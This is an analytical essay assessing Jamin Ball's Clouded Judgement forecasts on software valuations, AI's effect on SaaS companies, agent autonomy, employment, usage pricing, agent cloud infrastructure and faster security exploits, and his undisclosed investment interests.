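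Ball also made a bolder forecast, that the share prices of nine leading software companies would have gone "up and to the right" in five years, though they might have corrections of 10 to 15% along the way. The nine, which he called "Secular Growth Stars", were Shopify, Datadog, Zoom, Okta, DocuSign, CrowdStrike, Fastly, Twilio and Zscaler. Some investors, by contrast, were predicting a crash in software shares, which they called the "SaaSpocalypse".

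Ball pointed out that the move to the cloud was still at an early stage and that existing customers kept spending more. He also cited his lesson from Datadog about market size. He thought the leader in each market was now taking about 80% of the value, up from 50%, though he admitted he had no data for this.

He argued that fast growth could make up for a falling multiple. He imagined a company with $200 million in revenue that would grow by 75%, 55% and 45% over the next three years. At 30 times the next year's revenue of $350 million, it would be worth $10.5 billion. Two years later, the next year's revenue would be about $787 million. Even if the multiple had dropped to 20 times, the company would be worth $15.7 billion, or 50% more.

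The arithmetic is correct, and it worked for a while. The software company Snowflake's multiple fell about 35% in 2021, but its shares rose about 20% because its expected revenue grew so much. Then multiples fell much further than Ball had allowed for. His imaginary company needs a multiple of at least 13.3x to keep its original value. At the November 2022 median for fast-growing companies, 7.8x, it would be worth $6.1 billion, over 40% less than its original value, despite growing exactly as he had hoped.

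Share prices of the nine real companies diverged widely between the end of July 2020 and the end of July 2025. CrowdStrike's roughly quadrupled, Zscaler's about doubled, and Datadog's and Shopify's rose more modestly. Okta, Twilio, DocuSign and Zoom each lost more than half their value, and Fastly lost more than 90%. Someone who put equal amounts into all nine would have made a small profit, mostly from CrowdStrike, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies nearly doubled.

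So the forecast failed for five of the nine, and for the group as an investment, but the industry kept growing. In Clouded Judgement's *Strong Q2 Earnings* (2025), Ball reported that growth in new ARR across the companies he follows was the highest in five years. He had been too optimistic about what investors would keep paying for that growth.

He may also have relied too much on one extraordinary quarter. Seven of the nine were among the eight standouts in his June essay, written when lockdowns were lifting demand for companies like Zoom. Fastly, which speeds up websites by storing copies of their content closer to users, didn't fit his theory about market leaders. He had listed its market as an exception because Fastly and Cloudflare had both built good businesses there.

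Ball warned readers that his argument was conjecture and that he "could be completely wrong". He told Lieberman that he hadn't bought all nine, partly because he didn't understand some of them well enough.

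## What he has argued about AI and software

Software shares crashed again in early 2026, this time because investors feared that AI would ruin the business. Tedeschi (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS*, put the loss at nearly $1 trillion by early February. Ball wrote about the crash three weeks in a row and concluded that investors were wrong in the short term but probably right in the long term.

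### Will AI destroy software companies?

In *Software is Dead...Again!* (Clouded Judgement, January 30, 2026), Ball explained that investors used to treat a mature SaaS company like an annuity. They estimated its cash flow for the next ten years and added a "terminal value" for everything after that. This method works only if customers keep renewing and the company still has a business in year 11.

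Suppose a company will make $100 million in cash next year, and investors want a 10% return. If it makes the same amount every year forever, it is worth $1 billion today, and $386 million of that comes from cash made after the tenth year. If customers leave and the cash shrinks by 10% a year, the company is worth only $500 million. The first year's cash is the same in both cases, so investors can halve the price of a company that has just reported a good quarter.

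Ball didn't believe the popular fear that customers would replace the software they rent with their own through "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. In Clouded Judgement's *Build vs Buy* (2026), he pointed out that somebody also has to secure the program, fix it and keep it legal for as long as the company uses it. A vendor spreads those costs over thousands of customers.

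He worried more about competition. If code costs almost nothing to write, ten startups can each build a new system for managing customers and sales, designed for AI agents and priced by use. Companies would still buy software, but sellers would have to compete much harder for their business.

In the February 6 Clouded Judgement, Ball returned to another danger, which he calls "front door" risk. A salesperson might ask an agent to update a customer's record and never open the sales software. The vendor still stores the record, but the agent's maker can charge for the new work. Ball guessed, without explaining the figure, that maybe 10% of existing software companies would capture this new growth.

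He expected the others to decline slowly. The head of a very large business had just told him that it was moving to SAP, the German business software company, because no AI startup offered a replacement. He also mentioned Nokia, which had about 40% of the phone market when the iPhone came out and is still worth about $40 billion. But Nokia was worth about $150 billion in 2007, so the example is little reassurance to shareholders.

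On January 30, Ball wrote that a few quarters of stable customer retention would reassure investors. Two weeks later he weakened his own test with a chart of newspaper companies. Their shares fell from 2002 as investors anticipated the threat from the internet, but forecasts of their earnings rose for about five years before the earnings collapsed. He thought software companies were better protected than newspapers, but if they followed the same pattern, they could report good retention until 2030 and still be in terminal decline.

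So far they have passed the test. Median net revenue retention rose from 108% in January to 110% on July 24, according to Clouded Judgement's *The World Isn’t Zero Sum* (2026). Median annual revenue growth rose from 13% to 16%. Share prices took longer to rise. Ball had joked that his newsletter would spontaneously combust if the median revenue multiple fell below 3.0x, and in late April it was exactly 3.0x. In late November it was back up to 4.4x, slightly below the 4.7x at the start of the year.

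*Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in October that a software fund had risen 41% since April. A week earlier, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) quoted several analysts who thought fears of AI disruption had been largely overstated. They pointed to a sharp rise in expected earnings.

Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe, has better evidence than share prices. He tracked payments to an average of 72,000 SaaS businesses a week, leaving out AI companies. These payments grew by 21% from January to early September, compared with 14% over a similar period in 2025. The typical business slowed down during the crash but recovered afterward. Stripe's data doesn't include payments made elsewhere, and most of the 72,000 businesses must be far smaller than the companies Ball follows. Still, businesses less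 than a year old grew especially fast, which fits Ball's prediction that many new competitors would emerge.

Ball's short-term call was therefore right, and his long-term one is still open. The best argument against it is that cheaper coding also helps existing companies, which already have customers, data and sales teams. Ball replied that these companies move too slowly and can't hire the best AI engineers. That may be true, but he offered only general reasoning.

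There are also some warning signs. The consultancy Bain says customers are moving money from ordinary software to AI tools, which has already slowed many vendors' growth. Medians don't show how the weakest companies are doing, such as the task management firm Asana, whose retention was 96%. Ball's median payback period rose from 33 months in May to 48 in July. More competition would cause this by making each new customer cost more to win. But the increase could also be seasonal, since software companies sign many contracts at the end of the year.

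Ball expected the gap between winners and losers to widen, and investors do seem to be sorting companies this way. Meritech (2026), a venture firm, found that shares of software companies that clearly benefit from AI had done much better than the rest, especially in 2026. But Meritech chose which companies belonged in each group, and share prices may have influenced its choices, since a rising price makes a company look like an AI winner.

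### Letting AI act

Front-door risk depends on companies trusting agents to act on their own. In *Authority Is the AI Bottleneck* (2026), published in Clouded Judgement, Ball argued that most don't yet. He distinguished "assistive" AI, which drafts an email for a person to send, from "authoritative" AI, which sends it. Assistive AI saves time, but the work still goes only as fast as someone can approve it, so costs and staffing hardly change.

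An invented example shows the difference. A shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day, and an employee takes two minutes to approve each of the AI's suggestions, which adds up to 33 hours of work. If the shop lets the AI pay the 800 smallest refunds on its own, employees spend less than seven hours on the rest. At $25 an hour, this saves about $670 a day. If the AI wrongly pays 2% of those 800 refunds, and they average $25, the mistakes cost $400. At 4% they cost $800, and the shop would do better to have employees approve every refund, assuming they never make mistakes.

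Ball recommended that a company start with a narrow job like this one, set tight limits, decide which records the AI should rely on, and have a way to undo its mistakes. He said the teams getting the best returns from AI were doing this, but he named none of them and gave no figures.

He also asked who is accountable when the software makes a mistake, which is the hardest objection to his argument. A shop can tolerate a mistaken refund, but a bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage has to explain itself to the customer and perhaps a court, so it might sensibly keep a person in charge even if that's slower. Ball expects trust to grow as it did with cloud computing, but customers trusted cloud companies to store data and keep services running, which requires much less trust than relying on software's judgment.

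By late November, Ball was hoping that agents would one day do much of the work of managing customer accounts, but he said fast-growing companies still had to hire people for it.

### Will there be more jobs?

In January, Ball treated unchanged staffing plans as a sign that AI wasn't accomplishing much. In April, he predicted that AI would cause an explosion of employment. The two views are compatible if each task takes fewer people but people want far more tasks done.

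In Clouded Judgement's *The AI-Driven Employment Explosion* (2026), Ball uses a distinction between a job and its tasks from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. A software engineer's job is to build good software, and writing code is one task within it. If AI writes the code, the engineer can build more software, and Ball thinks companies want far more software than they can get. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

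Ball allowed that coding might take up 60 to 70% of an engineer's time, and said AI could then let each engineer produce three to four times as much. That is slightly too high, because even if coding took no time at all, an engineer would produce 2.5 to 3.3 times as much. At 3.3 times, employment would rise only if companies wanted more than 3.3 times as much software, and Ball gave no estimate of how much more they would buy.

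He relied on historical examples instead. The number of bank tellers in the United States doubled between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, even though cash machines had arrived. The machines eventually cut the number of tellers a branch needed from about 21 to 13, so banks opened more branches. The number of lawyers also grew after computers sped up research and drafting, as did the number of radiologists, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace them.

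Ball got the branch figures, and his charts of tellers and lawyers, from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and didn't give the underlying sources. The branch figures may cover different years, because staffing per branch fell only once cash machines were widespread. Based on those figures, banks needed about 60% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. American banks now have far fewer tellers than they did in the 2000s, because customers bank on their phones.

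His other example was a coachman who learns to drive a car and finds more work than ever. The strongest objection came from a reader who asked in the comments what happens to that driver when cars drive themselves. Unlike a cash machine, which couldn't learn to sell mortgages, AI may learn the new tasks as well as the old ones. Ball's argument holds only if AI remains unable to do some valuable part of the job, and the same reader noted that coding agents were already starting to plan and design software.

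Employment figures from around the time of his essay don't show an explosion. Fortune (2026) reported that 5.6 to 5.7% of recent American graduates were unemployed at the end of 2025, compared with 4.2% of all adults. People with bachelor's degrees made up a quarter of the unemployed, a record. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since 2022, mainly because fewer young people were getting into them.

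AI may not be the main cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, judged that AI's effect on total employment was probably still small, though it might explain part of the weak market for graduates. The figures also predate Ball's essay, and he set no date for his prediction, so they can't disprove it. But they don't support it either, since an early boom in demand for office workers should show up in hiring.

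### Paying for work instead of seats

Most SaaS companies charge per "seat", meaning for each person who uses the software, but AI agents don't need seats. If a customer has 100 support staff at $600 a year each, the vendor collects $60,000. If agents let the customer manage with 50, the vendor collects $30,000, even though its software may be handling more work than before.

In *The Death of Per-Seat Pricing?*, published in Clouded Judgement on May 1, 2026, Ball cited a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that all of the company's per-user businesses would become "a per-user and usage business". Ball argued that Microsoft had the most to lose from this change because it sells the most seats, so its willingness to go first was good evidence that the change was happening. About 60% of customers for its Dynamics 365 customer service software were already buying credits for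 usage. Microsoft also reported weaker Dynamics renewals while customers worked out how to divide their spending.

Ball advised founders to switch early, and said nearly every startup he had worked with through such a change wished it had switched sooner. He admitted this would make his own measures less reliable. ARR is easy to calculate when customers pay a fixed subscription. When they pay by use, a busy month can look like growth, and a quiet month can look like lost customers.

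Bain found in another brief that most companies moving beyond seats were adding usage charges on top of them. About one in five AI-native software companies still relied mainly on seats. This contradicts Ball's headline more than his essay, in which he said that the seat would survive as a way to package prepaid usage. A reader raised a better objection, that agents decide for themselves how much to do. Charging for usage protects the vendor from shrinking seat counts but makes customers' bills unpredictable, and they may demand a fixed price again.

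### Computers for millions of agents

Ball (2026) argued in *The Agent Cloud* that existing cloud services aren't suited to running AI agents because engineers designed those services to let one application serve millions of people.

An online shop in 2012 ran the same program on many rented servers. A load balancer sent each visitor to whichever server was free, and all the servers used one database. Any server could handle any visitor, so the shop added servers when it got busy. The shop wanted to use as much of each server's capacity as possible.

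If a million agents are each fixing a different bug, each one has to run the code it writes to see if it works. Nobody has checked that code, so each agent needs a "sandbox", an isolated computer where a mistake can't damage anything else. An agent may have to wait overnight for a person's answer, so it needs to save its work and resume later. It might also copy the whole sandbox to try two fixes from the same starting point.

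The sandbox has to start quickly too. A 30-second wait hardly matters for a server that will run for a month, but it would make an agent's ten-second task take 40 seconds. Ball compared sandboxes to the old virtual servers and compared saved work to the old file storage. In his description, a router that chooses which AI model should handle each request takes the place of the load balancer. Agents also need "inference", the computing that produces a model's answers, and companies need ways to train models for their own use.

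Ball expects all this to "dwarf" the cloud infrastructure that companies built for ordinary applications, but he gave no figures for either market. His prediction repeats the lesson he took from Datadog, that infrastructure markets grow larger than investors expect. That may well be true here. According to RedMonk's *Workers at 10, the Agentic Internet, & Slop Forks* (2026), agents now generate more than half of web traffic.

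The same interview weakens his claim that the infrastructure has to be new. Rita Kozlov of Cloudflare describes a ten-year-old service that runs customers' programs in small compartments and starts them without delay. Many agents could share a machine this way. An agent that has to install ordinary software still needs something closer to a full computer, but Amazon and Google could offer that too. Startups may therefore get less of the market than Ball expects, even if he is right about its size.

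He published the forecast only a month ago, so it is too early to test. That same week, Dropbox bought Tigris, a storage company he mentioned, and he congratulated Pierre, which makes tools for storing code, on its sale to OpenAI. The two sales show that buyers want this technology, but they also suggest that the companies making it may not stay independent of larger ones for long.

### Faster attacks and rushed repairs

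AI agents that write code can also look for weaknesses in it. In *Security Armageddon*, Ball (2026) distinguished a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software, from an exploit, which is a way to use that weakness for harm. Attackers used to need time to turn a vulnerability into an exploit, and often never managed to, so security teams could leave some vulnerabilities alone and repair the rest carefully.

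Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly found weakness into an attack, and a company needs 14 days to test its fix. The company finishes with 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same testing leaves the company exposed for 13 days. The company can hurry the fix, but a hasty change to one program can break others that depend on it.

Ball used this to explain a run of serious outages in November at airlines, banks and government agencies. He didn't think they were all attacks, and noted that the organizations had described many of them as ordinary failures. He guessed that companies were rushing out repairs and breaking their own systems, but called this "just a hunch". He also expected the rushed repairs to create new weaknesses and lead to more attacks.

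The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. Faster attacks give companies an obvious reason to hurry, but outages have many other causes, and Ball didn't connect any outage to a security repair. Investigators' reports could settle this by showing what each organization changed just before its systems failed. Defenders have AI too, and if it can write and test repairs as quickly as it finds weaknesses, the 14 days in the example will also shrink.

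### His views on AI risk

This essay is Ball's most direct warning about harm from AI. He had already raised security in an April issue of Clouded Judgement, which opened with a week of breaches that included leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. His January essay dealt with a narrower kind of control, how a company can limit its own AI and undo the AI's actions.

He is otherwise cheerful about AI, and called himself "hyper-optimistic" in July. None of the essays discussed here takes a position on regulation or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A newsletter about software valuations wouldn't necessarily cover either, and he may have discussed them elsewhere, so their absence here doesn't show what he thinks about them.

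### Writing about companies that Altimeter owns

Ball is often optimistic about companies in which Altimeter has a stake. In July, he considered in Clouded Judgement whether cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought open and closed models would both thrive because total spending was growing so fast. If spending on models rose from $100 billion to $400 billion while the closed models' share fell from 90% to 60%, spending on them would still grow from $90 billion to $240 billion. He made the same argument about Nvidia and its rivals.

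In the essay, Ball told readers not to worry about Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, but he didn't mention his firm's investments in them. Altimeter joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and reportedly joined Anthropic's in May 2026. Nvidia was among its largest listed holdings at the end of September. Ball's argument might still be right, and he conceded that open models take some money from the closed ones.

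His agent cloud essay overlaps more closely with his own work. He listed software for running long jobs, which is Inngest's business, among the things agents will need, but he didn't name Inngest. He named Baseten, Fireworks and Modal, which run AI models for other companies, without saying whether Altimeter held a stake in any of them. None of the three is among the six investments listed in his conference biography.

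According to the standard notice about Altimeter's investments in his issues from January to July, the firm may trade against the views he expresses, but the notice doesn't list the firm's holdings. In 2020, while praising Datadog, he told Lieberman's listeners that he owned shares in the company. That disclosure was more useful to them than the notice is to his readers now.
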